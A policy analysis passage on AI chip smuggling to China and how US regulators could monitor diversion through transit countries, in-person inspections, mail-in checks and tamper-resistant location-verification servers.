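The Russian route shows the danger of planning only around China. No timing limit based on the distance from India to the Chinese border would have exposed it. A simpler check, asking why a pharmaceutical company needed 8,000 AI chips and where it was running them, might have exposed it.

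### Singapore's invoices and Malaysia's missing exports

Chips may never pass through the country where their buyer is billed, so sales figures can mislead about routes. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. But shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%, according to company filings cited in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), a commentary in Fortune. At least eight-ninths of the hardware billed there must therefore have gone somewhere else. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing.

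An inspector posted to Singapore because of the billing figures would therefore find few of the chips. The invoices could still be useful, because the companies that hold them may know where the goods went. Nvidia has since begun to report revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which is no better a guide to where chips are.

Customs records track goods more closely. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

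Such gaps can have innocent causes. Two customs services may classify the same machine differently or follow different rules for goods passing through a free-trade zone. If smuggling explains most of this gap, the false declarations were probably made in Malaysia, since Chinese customs recorded the servers when they arrived. That would favour checking Malaysia's exports over checking its imports.

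The gap is also too small to account for most estimates of smuggling. The chips in the Indian case cost about $37,500 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 chips, less than a fifth of one estimate of 450,000 for the same two years. The calculation is rough because prices vary and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, but it suggests that many diverted chips took other routes or crossed the border under another description.

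### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, Caro reports. The scale of the smuggling is much less certain.

A working paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, announced the paper in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China…* (2025). Grunewald and Fist used a statistical model based on public evidence, which allowed for the possibility that the evidence was inaccurate.

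Part of that evidence came from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, described in CNAS (2025), that found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. Together, the listings implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. For example, several sellers might be advertising the same stock, and smugglers who already have buyers would have no reason to advertise.

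Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts a faster chip as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, but that figure counts chips, so the two totals don't necessarily conflict. The 450,000 and the 140,000 for 2024 may also come from different models, so subtracting one from the other may not give a reliable figure for 2025.

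Epoch AI counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting. If its median estimate of total smuggling is right, a little over half remains undetected, and at the top of its range, about four-fifths does. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%. At 90%, the total would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's range.

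### Why known cases are a skewed sample

Half or more of diverted chips go undetected, and these may not follow the same routes as the ones that are caught. All four American prosecutions involve a company in the United States, although many chips never enter the country. US investigators can obtain an American company's bank records and arrest its managers. They can do far less when a Taiwanese factory supplies a Malaysian reseller that sells to a buyer in Shenzhen.

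This bias can grow if agencies use past cases to decide where to send staff. Suppose, hypothetically, that smugglers send 100 shipments a year through each of two countries. Investigators catch 20 in the first, where they have an office, and 2 in the second. Because the first country has more recorded cases, the agency moves staff there, and the next year it catches 30 there and 1 in the second. The first country now has thirty times as many recorded cases that year, though the amount of smuggling through each country hasn't changed.

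A better guide would be the number of chips sold to a country minus the number regulators can find there, because it doesn't depend on where investigators already are. If buyers in a country had declared 50,000 chips and only 35,000 had ever responded to a landmark, BIS would have 15,000 to trace, even if no prosecutor had ever brought a case there. Some of those would be spares or waiting for a building to be finished.

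A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur can confirm which chips are really running in Malaysia, so those sold to a shell company stand out because they don't respond. It can't detect a crate of chips at the airport. Landmarks should therefore be close to a transit country's working data centres, even if smugglers use a port at the other end of the country.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne. Nvidia, the Chinese ministries and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' questions.

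The United States has approved sales to Chinese customers, but Beijing does not want to depend on American technology and has not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several big internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also moved through intermediaries and indirect routes.

If the figure is right, the stockpile holds more chips than the 450,000 that smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two years. If even 5% of it were diverted, that would be 30,000 chips, almost four times as many as in the Indian case.

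Putting a landmark next to the warehouses would be a mistake, because the chips there are in storage and can't reply, and under US law they are already in China. Distinguishing Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just over the boundary, would require extremely fast replies and be of little use, because a licensed customer may use the chips in either city. BIS needs to know whether each chip reaches the company named on its licence. A chip has been diverted if it goes to a different Chinese firm or is re-exported to Russia.

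The stockpile could also overwhelm a registry that flags every exported chip that hasn't responded within three months. Such a registry would flag 600,000 chips at once, and the few that were actually missing would be hard to identify. It would need a separate category for chips in declared storage and an independent way to confirm that they were still there. Inspectors would be the obvious choice, but they would need Beijing's cooperation.

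A more practical place to start is the American laboratory that tests a sample from each batch of H200s before export. Officials could require it to record the identity of every chip. BIS could then distinguish licensed H200s from those smuggled in through Malaysia when they first went online in China. The records would not prevent later resale.

### Should monitoring follow the known routes?

BIS can't watch every port, and it has good reasons to concentrate on the routes it knows. A large smuggling operation needs a freight company, a warehouse and an importer with a believable reason to buy thousands of chips, and arranging these in another country may take months. Separate groups have used Malaysia, which suggests that it offers something they can't easily find elsewhere. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would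 be impossible. By that standard, forcing a ring to rebuild its supply chain counts as a success.

But shell companies are cheap and easy to replace. The Tampa group allegedly used both Malaysia and Thailand, and a smuggler who faces a new licence requirement in Kuala Lumpur can look for a buyer in a country that has none. Brazil and Indonesia do not appear in any of the cases above, yet BIS put both on its November list. BIS may have unpublished evidence, or it may expect smugglers to go there next.

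If new checks make smugglers switch routes, whether that cancels the benefit depends on how well regulators watch the next-best route. Suppose 100,000 chips a year pass through one country and inspectors stop 10% of them. New checks raise that share to 50%, and smugglers reroute 70,000 of the chips through a neighbouring country.

| Detection rate in the neighbouring country | Chips stopped there | Chips stopped on the old route | Total |
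|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,000 | 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2% | 1,400 | 15,000 | 16,400 |

Inspectors stopped only 10,000 chips before the new checks, so the crackdown still helps in both cases. But if all the smugglers moved and the neighbour's detection rate were 2%, inspectors would stop 2,000 chips, fewer than before the crackdown. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates a reason not to move inspectors from other countries to Malaysia.

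Most inspectors and checkpoints therefore belong on the known routes, with some capacity reserved for countries that have few or no recorded cases. Landmarks, by contrast, should go wherever there are many legally installed chips to clear of suspicion. They may also be easier to move. Transformer reports that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100s used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, so a regulator might be able to rent a landmark in a new country well before it could open an office there.

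### Renting chips without moving them

A Chinese company can get computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it from cloud providers abroad. According to press reports that Crawford collected, some servers with restricted Blackwell chips went to two Malaysian companies, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. If those chips are still in their declared data centres, they would pass every location check.

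Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* uses this problem to argue against location tracking. A chip in Singapore might be running services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound objection to treating location as proof of compliance, but a weaker reason to abandon location checks, because a regulator also needs to know if the chip has left Singapore.

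Before the November rule, Tang and Tran called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. The rule requires a licence above a threshold equal to about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling. Tang and Tran had warned that customers could get around such thresholds by splitting their work among many small rentals. Ten unconnected data centres could together supply about 5,700 such chips without any one exceeding the threshold.

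The rule partly addresses this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one unit. Training one large model across ten sites would probably require such links, but running ten separate copies of a finished model would not.

Data centres already above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. Some Chinese customers could lose access if their suppliers fail to get one. Tang and Tran predicted that tighter limits on renting might push companies back towards buying hardware, including from smugglers. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were already asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a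 year earlier, and over 20 million yuan for one with Blackwell chips.

Prices like these make smuggling more profitable, so the months around the February deadline would be a bad time to reduce checks on physical routes. Investigators will need the data centres' customer and billing records to find the companies that continue to rent. Cloud providers already measure each customer's use to charge for it, but a customer who signs up through an intermediary may appear under another company's name.

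## Where should in-person checks take place, in transit and after delivery?

Checks in transit are most useful at the airports and free trade zones where smugglers relabel servers and send them on. After delivery, inspectors need to be within a day's travel of the data centres and warehouses where buyers claim to keep their chips. Landmarks can't time a chip that is in a crate or switched off, so an inspector has to check it in person. Inspectors usually need some help from the host state, because its officers open the crates and can keep foreign inspectors out.

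### Comparing the paperwork

One check on goods in transit needs no site abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest taking a random sample of exported chips and tracing each one through its documents, which BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could do. The checker would first compare the licence with the invoice, the purchase order, the buyer's statement of intended use and the exporter's electronic pre-shipment filing. The checker would then review the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's records. If the licence and waybill both list 400 chips but the warehouse logged 350, the missing 50 would need to be explained.

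BIS already has access to the export filings, and language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and sales become impractical to trace once resellers in several countries are involved. Avellar and Grunewald would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

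Genuine documents can also be misleading. If a Malaysian company signs for a shipment and sends it to China the following week under another description, every record up to the signature will match. Reconciling the documents can reveal that goods never arrived, but not that they were re-exported after delivery.

### Customs checks in a free trade zone

On 15 October 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Malaysia's main airport intercepted 30 servers containing advanced AI chips. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, the paperwork described them as electric components. They were on their way from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025 for the export, transit or transshipment of powerful US-origin AI chips. Customs linked the shipment to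 a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June, when officers seized 72 servers in the same zone.

In a free trade zone, companies can store, repack and re-export goods without formally importing them. This helps smugglers, but it also makes the zone a good place for a checkpoint, because the goods stay there for a while under customs supervision. The permit rule also gives Malaysian officers grounds under their own law to hold the goods. Without it, shipping a server through Malaysia might break only American rules.

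The two seizures totaled 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each server held eight. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved 450,000 chips in two years. If they still move chips at that rate, the seized chips amount to little more than one day's traffic.

Officers can't open every crate labelled as electric components, but reconciling export and import records could help them choose. Suppose an exporter's filings in Taiwan showed 30 servers leaving for Kuala Lumpur, but no Malaysian record showed 30 servers arriving. Officers could use the waybill number to identify which consignment to open. The two customs services would have to exchange records quickly, because air freight may spend only a day or two in the zone.

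### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities hide trackers in some shipments, according to an August 2025 Reuters story republished as Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Two people in the server trade described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and even inside the servers. BIS is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may take part.

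Where agents can install a tracker depends partly on the law. One of Reuters' sources said that agents sometimes needed only administrative approval, but that a warrant made the results easier to use in a criminal case. Reason describes a stricter rule, under which the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent. An American warrant is most useful on American soil. In a 1985 case, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. A server that a factory in Taiwan sells directly to a Malaysian reseller never passes through the United States.

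Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. An affidavit in a US prosecution quotes a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing H200s. Smugglers who repack the servers also leave behind any tracker in the original packaging. When a tracker stops transmitting, investigators can't tell whether someone found it or its battery ran out.

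A tracker can help investigators decide where to look even if smugglers eventually throw it away. If several trackers stop at the same warehouse outside Kuala Lumpur before their signals cut out, smugglers are probably repacking the chips there. Inspectors can then visit the warehouse, and customs officers can open shipments handled by the freight company at that address.

### How earlier programmes chose foreign ports

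The United States has had to choose foreign checkpoints before. After the attacks of September 2001, its customs service set up the Container Security Initiative, which stations American officers in foreign seaports to pick out high-risk containers bound for the United States and ask local customs to examine them before loading. The programme began with the 20 ports that sent the most containers to the United States and grew to 58 ports, which handled roughly 80% of US-bound containers.

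Choosing ports by volume covered a lot of cargo quickly, but the busiest ports were not always the riskiest. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied the customs service's risk model to recent shipping data. The programme was absent from about half of the ports the model rated high-risk, and about a fifth of its existing ports were in lower-risk places. Customs had not regularly reassessed the ports since 2005. Moving officers was also awkward, because a new port needed the host government's agreement and leaving an old one could offend an ally.

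Having officers in the right port did not guarantee an inspection either. A 2005 GAO audit found that staffing imbalances had left 35% of US-bound shipments from participating ports unscreened. It also found that host governments had not inspected 28% of the containers that American officers referred to them.

The Megaports Initiative, which the US Department of Energy started in 2003 to put radiation detectors in foreign seaports, used a more elaborate ranking. Its model used each port's container traffic, security, and distance from both the United States and sources of nuclear material. But the department needed host countries' permission to install anything. GAO reported in 2005 that the department had finished work at only two ports and was struggling to reach agreements with countries that had high-priority ones. By August 2012, the department had completed 42 of 100 planned ports.

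BIS could rank airports similarly, using the volume of server shipments, mismatches between customs records, known smuggling cases and how willing local customs officials are to help. Judging by the older programmes, it should repeat the ranking every year and choose a backup site in advance for each place where the host might refuse.

The comparison with the Container Security Initiative has limits. Its containers were heading for the United States, which could demand their cargo lists a day before loading and turn them away. The United States has no such power over a crate flying from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Nuclear material also gives off radiation that can be detected through a container wall, whereas an AI server may look much like any other server on an X-ray.

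Chips are also far easier to move than most cargo. All 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October, worth $12.2 million, would fit in one shipping container, and a single processor card fits in a suitcase. Smugglers can afford to fly goods this valuable, so a ranking for chips should start with airports rather than the seaports that both older programmes ranked.

### Where American inspectors are based

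The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, in which officials look into a buyer before the goods leave. The other 1,786 took place after shipment. These totals cover everything BIS controls, including firearms and aircraft parts, so AI chips account for only some of the checks.

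Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists 12 of them in ten cities: Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. If these 12 did 88% of the year's checks, each averaged about 135, or two to three a week. Agents based in the United States sometimes fly out to help. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024) attributes these trips to a shortage of staff.

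Several of these cities are well placed for checking AI chips. Most known diversion routes start in Taiwan, and an officer in Singapore can reach data centres in Johor by road. But the list includes no city in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, all of which BIS now considers riskier than normal. According to an amendment filed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), one officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have no assigned officer.

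The overseas staff had grown to 25 enforcement officials by July 2026, when the head of BIS asked Congress for enough money to post 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Judging by the known routes, Kuala Lumpur should be among the first cities to get an official.

Even 65 officials could not visit every reseller, but they may not need to spend much time in the largest data centres. Chips running there can respond to a landmark, so an occasional visit to confirm that the right machines are responding may be enough. Officials would then have more time to inspect servers in storage, chips that have never responded, and small companies with large orders.

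### When the host government blocks a check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs some governments to schedule its visits, and those governments can block a visit by not replying. Under the bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a company awaiting a check can be put on the Entity List if the host government keeps refusing to cooperate, even if the company itself has done nothing wrong.

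A policy memo issued the same day, 7 October 2022, set the timetable. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* explains that BIS generally starts adding a company to its Unverified List if the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they must get a written statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS moves the company to the Entity List. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said the second step would depend on whether the delay was extreme enough (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

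BIS put 31 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the Unverified List that October and removed nine that it had verified. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* points out that the second 60-day period began immediately for parties already on the list. In December BIS removed another 27 parties after successful checks and added dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List.

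The removals suggest that the deadline worked, at least for companies that wanted to keep buying American goods and could press their government to let inspectors in. The Entity List additions are harder to interpret because BIS also lists companies for reasons unrelated to blocked checks.

This pressure should work on a Malaysian cloud company that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it will not work on a shell company set up to place one order and disappear. The two waiting periods also total 120 days, which is ample time to empty a warehouse.

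### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

The largest American AI chip smuggling case shows how people might try to fool an inspector who gets in. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges, which are allegations unless a court convicts the men.

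According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which went through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they continued to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. That would be more than 1,200 servers if each was worth about $400,000, the value that Malaysian customs put on the servers it seized.

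When Super Micro's compliance team wanted to see the servers the buyer claimed to have in storage, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers. Some stood in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025, and some of those were used again for a later Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

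The Justice Department does not say whether the dummies fooled anyone, but an inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers would have found that they matched the paperwork. The case also suggests that visual checks are less reliable in a warehouse than in a working data centre, where a dummy would stand out because it did no computing.

### Making inspections harder to fake

In response to the case, Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies give inspectors the names and credentials of their representatives before a visit, so that inspectors can check who is accompanying them. They also want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to examine labels and stickers for signs of tampering. Attestation would be a stronger test, because it requires a cryptographic key that a dummy doesn't have.

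Inspectors must switch the server on to use attestation, and many warehouses are not equipped for that, since a server with eight chips can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load. Inspectors could instead choose a few boxes at random and follow them to a nearby data centre with a test bench, which could serve every warehouse in the area.

Inspectors would not need to test many chips, because the chance of picking at least one dummy depends mainly on the proportion of dummies rather than on how many chips the warehouse holds. The figures below are calculated for a large stock.

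| Share of servers that are dummies | Random picks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Sampling therefore works well against a buyer that has sold most of its stock, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, but poorly against an employee who steals a few servers. The inspectors must choose the boxes themselves and supervise them until the test, because staff could otherwise steer the inspectors towards the real machines.

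Advance notice gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced inspections, but a host government may insist on scheduling visits. Inspectors could then agree on a date and a city, and name the building only on the morning of the visit. If a company has a single warehouse, they could at least keep the list of serial numbers secret until they arrive.

Auditors can avoid travel by inspecting sites over video. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions and rate both as moderately effective. In one, fixed cameras send encrypted footage to the auditor, and each camera is in view of another so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. In the other, an employee carries a camera around the building and follows the auditor's instructions. Their main worry is that an owner could use AI to convincingly fake the footage in real time. The auditor can make this harder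 with unexpected requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The cameras can also carry cryptographic certificates that identify the device filming.

Those precautions would not expose a dummy server, because the camera would be sending real footage of it. A video inspection of stored servers should therefore include switching some on and checking their signatures. The landmark method could then confirm that the signed replies came from nearby.

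Fixed cameras may be more useful between inspections than during them. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded the two men relabelling the dummies. Servers in long-term storage should rarely be moved, so a reviewer could quickly find the hours when someone handled them. Footage from a data centre where technicians replace parts every day would be much harder to interpret.

### Asking owners to send in their chips

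Inspectors can avoid being shown a staged building by having randomly chosen chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose having the chips sent to a US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

Even a 24-hour deadline can't prove that the chip was already in the country when the request went out. A flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could pull a chip from a server in Shenzhen in the morning and have it in Malaysia that night. Meeting the deadline is almost no evidence of whether the chip was in Johor or Singapore, because the two are a short drive apart.

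Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, partly to make it harder to send a chip from the wrong country. The courier's record shows where it collected the parcel, although a smuggler might have carried the chip there first. BIS could make this harder by also setting a deadline for collection, say six hours after the request. The smuggler would then have little time to remove the chip, get it through two sets of customs and reach the right city.

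It could also ask for many chips at once. Bringing one chip back from Shenzhen is inconvenient, but bringing back 30 means taking several servers offline and quickly moving over a million dollars of hardware across a border. The table of random picks applies here too. If an owner has diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 29 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. A shell company that has sold all its chips and closed will fail the first request.

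Honest owners would lose the use of a chip for a few days. Avellar and Grunewald think this burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend owners a substitute from a reserve. Newer hardware may be harder to send. Some of Nvidia's Blackwell systems put two AI chips and an ordinary processor on one board, so the owner might have to remove and post the whole board.

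An embassy would need a secure storeroom, a standard procedure for receiving chips, and staff who could recognise a replica or a serial number moved from one chip to another. To confirm a chip's identity by attestation, the embassy would also need a compatible machine to run the chip in. Few diplomatic posts are likely to have one, and each new generation of chips could require a different one.

Commercial Service staff already make some end-use checks for BIS, but their main job is to help American companies sell abroad. In a 2025 report on firearms exports, GAO warned that without guidance, BIS could not be sure that these staff were properly qualified or impartial. A poorly trained clerk who accepted a replica would do more harm than a missed check, because the registry would show the diverted chip as in place.

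Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, to limit the cost. Of these, only Singapore had an export control officer in mid-2025. Owners in Malaysia could send their chips to Singapore until the embassy in Kuala Lumpur was ready, but this might require an export licence under the November rule. BIS would have to write an exception for chips travelling to and from its inspections.

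## How could a host state tamper with a landmark server, and what would reveal or defeat it?

A host state can silence a landmark server at any time, but that doesn't make a diverted chip look legal, because a chip passes the timing test only if it replies quickly. To hide diversion, the host has to make the landmark report shorter times than it measured, or mislead the regulator about where the landmark is. Sealed enclosures make this harder, and comparisons with landmarks in other countries can expose it. If restricted territory is far enough away, the regulator can also time the chips from a neighbouring country, out of the host's reach.

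### Three classes of adversary

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes three settings in which someone might attack a monitoring system. The settings differ in how much the attacker will spend and how much they fear discovery. IAPS adds examples and the level of protection each setting calls for.

| Class | Attacker's behaviour | Example | Protection needed |
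|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little, strongly wants to avoid discovery | US technology company | Basic security |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums, still wants to avoid discovery | Shell company, or a firm with suspicious ties to a hostile government | Exceptionally secure hardware or software |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums, doesn't mind discovery | Rogue state or its intelligence agency | Provably secure hardware or software |

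These examples are mostly chip owners, but a host state could belong to any of the classes. A government that only tolerates diversion may never tamper with a landmark itself. Its customs officers don't open crates, and its police ignore a technician who takes a bribe to unlock a server rack. The regulator then faces smugglers with private resources, and good commercial security with regular visits may be enough to stop them.

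A government that wants to hide diversion is far more dangerous, because it has an intelligence service and can order the data centre and the telephone company to help. Discovery could bring new licence requirements, so it will probably act covertly for as long as it hopes to keep buying American chips. The risk of leaving evidence of tampering deters such a host. It would deter an openly adversarial host, such as China might be, much less, although the regulator could still use the evidence to decide which readings to discard.

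Regulators should build every landmark on foreign soil to withstand a covertly adversarial host, even if the present government is friendly, because a landmark may stay in place for years and a government or an export rule can change in that time. The main transit countries don't currently appear to be trying to hide smuggling. Malaysian customs has seized servers in transit, and Singapore has charged three men with fraud, as Transformer reported.

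### What each kind of interference can achieve

| Interference | Effect on the timing test | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or the connection | No reading, so no chip passes | Backup landmarks, repeated checks |
| Getting into the machine | Could expose its signing key or alter its program | Sealed enclosure that erases the key |
| False timing reports | Could make a distant chip look near | Comparison with landmarks under other hosts |
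| Control of surrounding networks | Adds delay, so more chips fail, and can distort calibration | Fixed speed limit, landmarks on other networks |

Cutting a landmark server's power or slowing its network causes false alarms, which are a nuisance. Breaking into the server and falsifying its reports can make a chip in Shenzhen pass the location check, so defending against this deserves most of the security budget.

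### Power cuts and hostile networks

A long outage could give smugglers time to move chips without anyone noticing that the chips had stopped replying. The simplest precaution is a second landmark in another building, with its own power supply and network provider. The unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS report recommends repeating the measurements if an attack floods a server with traffic, since most such attacks last only hours. It also recommends a large network spread over several providers and regions, which would be very expensive to flood all at once.

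Repeated checks can also separate ordinary failures from suspicious ones. *5G CATS*, which would put a small mobile-network cell at each data centre, sets its time limit so that an honest chip fails about one check in 1,000. It flags a chip only if nine or more of its last 1,000 checks fail. If an honest chip's failures were independent, about one in a million of these 1,000-check windows would produce a false alarm.

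Failures are often not independent, since a single broken cable can make hundreds of chips fail together, but their pattern can still help identify the cause. If every chip that uses a landmark fails at the same moment, the fault probably lies with the landmark or its network. If 50 chips belonging to one company fail while their neighbours pass, the regulator should look at the company.

*5G CATS* also proposes giving each chip a lease, a short-lived permit to compute that the chip renews by passing a check. A chip that fails the check stops working when its lease runs out and starts again once it passes. A government that cut off the landmark would therefore shut down data centres in its own country. That discourages interference, but an accidental fault would shut them down too, so leases make backup landmarks even more important.

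A host state that controls the network is a more serious threat if regulators convert delays into distances using a curve fitted to local delays instead of the physical speed limit. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate this calibration, and that a cooperative internet provider would make the attack easier. If the network looks slower during calibration than it really is, the curve will later give distances that are too short. The host can't shift a limit based on the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum, because it doesn't depend on local measurements. Regulators may accept a fitted curve in a friendly country to reduce false alarms, but they should use the physical limit in a country they don't trust.

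### Guarding the machine

IAPS says a landmark's work is simple enough for an off-the-shelf server and recommends configuring the server to run only the programs it needs. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, because there is no web server or email program to exploit. IAPS also suggests a caged rack, which would keep out an unauthorized technician but not police with a court order and the building manager's keys.

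Better protection starts with a sealed enclosure around the server. O'Gara and colleagues describe several levels of enclosure. A tamper-resistant enclosure makes a break-in too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-indicating enclosure, which they call tamper-evident, doesn't stop a break-in but lets an inspector quickly see that one has happened. A tamper-respondent enclosure acts when it detects an intrusion, for instance by deleting the server's keys.

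In one tamper-respondent design, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the electronics, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. Opening or drilling through the case disturbs the mesh, which triggers the server to erase the secret key it uses to sign measurements. The landmark can then no longer produce results that the regulator will accept, so a break-in that could have led to false clearances causes an outage instead. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys this way.

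The circuit needs power, so an attacker might cut the supply before opening the case. A backup battery can keep the circuit running. Alternatively, the server can derive its key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure, even while the power is off, then prevents the server from reconstructing the key when it next starts. Researchers have also tried sending radio waves around the inside of a case and watching for changes in how they reflect.

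O'Gara and colleagues discuss these enclosures mainly as protection for AI chips, where they are hard to use because the chips give off a lot of heat and a false alert could interrupt an expensive training run. A landmark is much easier to seal. It does so little computing that it should run cool, and a false alert would disable one server until a technician could visit.

Tamper-indicating parts are useful only if someone inspects them. If inspectors last checked a seal in March and find it broken in September, they can't be sure of any reading from those six months. The regulator should keep the raw measurements from every landmark so it can recalculate results without the suspect one. Any chip that passed only because of that landmark would need another check. Monthly visits would leave far fewer chips in doubt, provided the host allows visits at short notice.

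### What signatures and attestation can prove

After a landmark server times a chip's reply, it signs a record of the response time and sends it to a computer outside the host state. If anyone alters the record on its way to the regulator, the signature no longer matches.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) uses signed pings to locate computers when some of the landmarks may be dishonest. A computer can't sign a message it hasn't yet received, so an honest landmark will never record a time that is too short. But a dishonest landmark can sign a false time, because the signature shows only which machine sent the report.

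Remote attestation is meant to close this gap. A protected area of the landmark's processor, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and signs it. The regulator accepts the landmark's measurements only if this fingerprint matches that of the approved program. The unsigned outline proposes running landmarks in enclaves for this reason.

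Attestation is vulnerable because the host state has physical control of the landmark server, which contains the key that makes the attestation believable. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of on-chip security technologies are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. An attacker might extract a landmark's key just as an owner might extract a chip's, and the landmark's key could be more valuable to an attacker because one landmark may verify the locations of thousands of chips.

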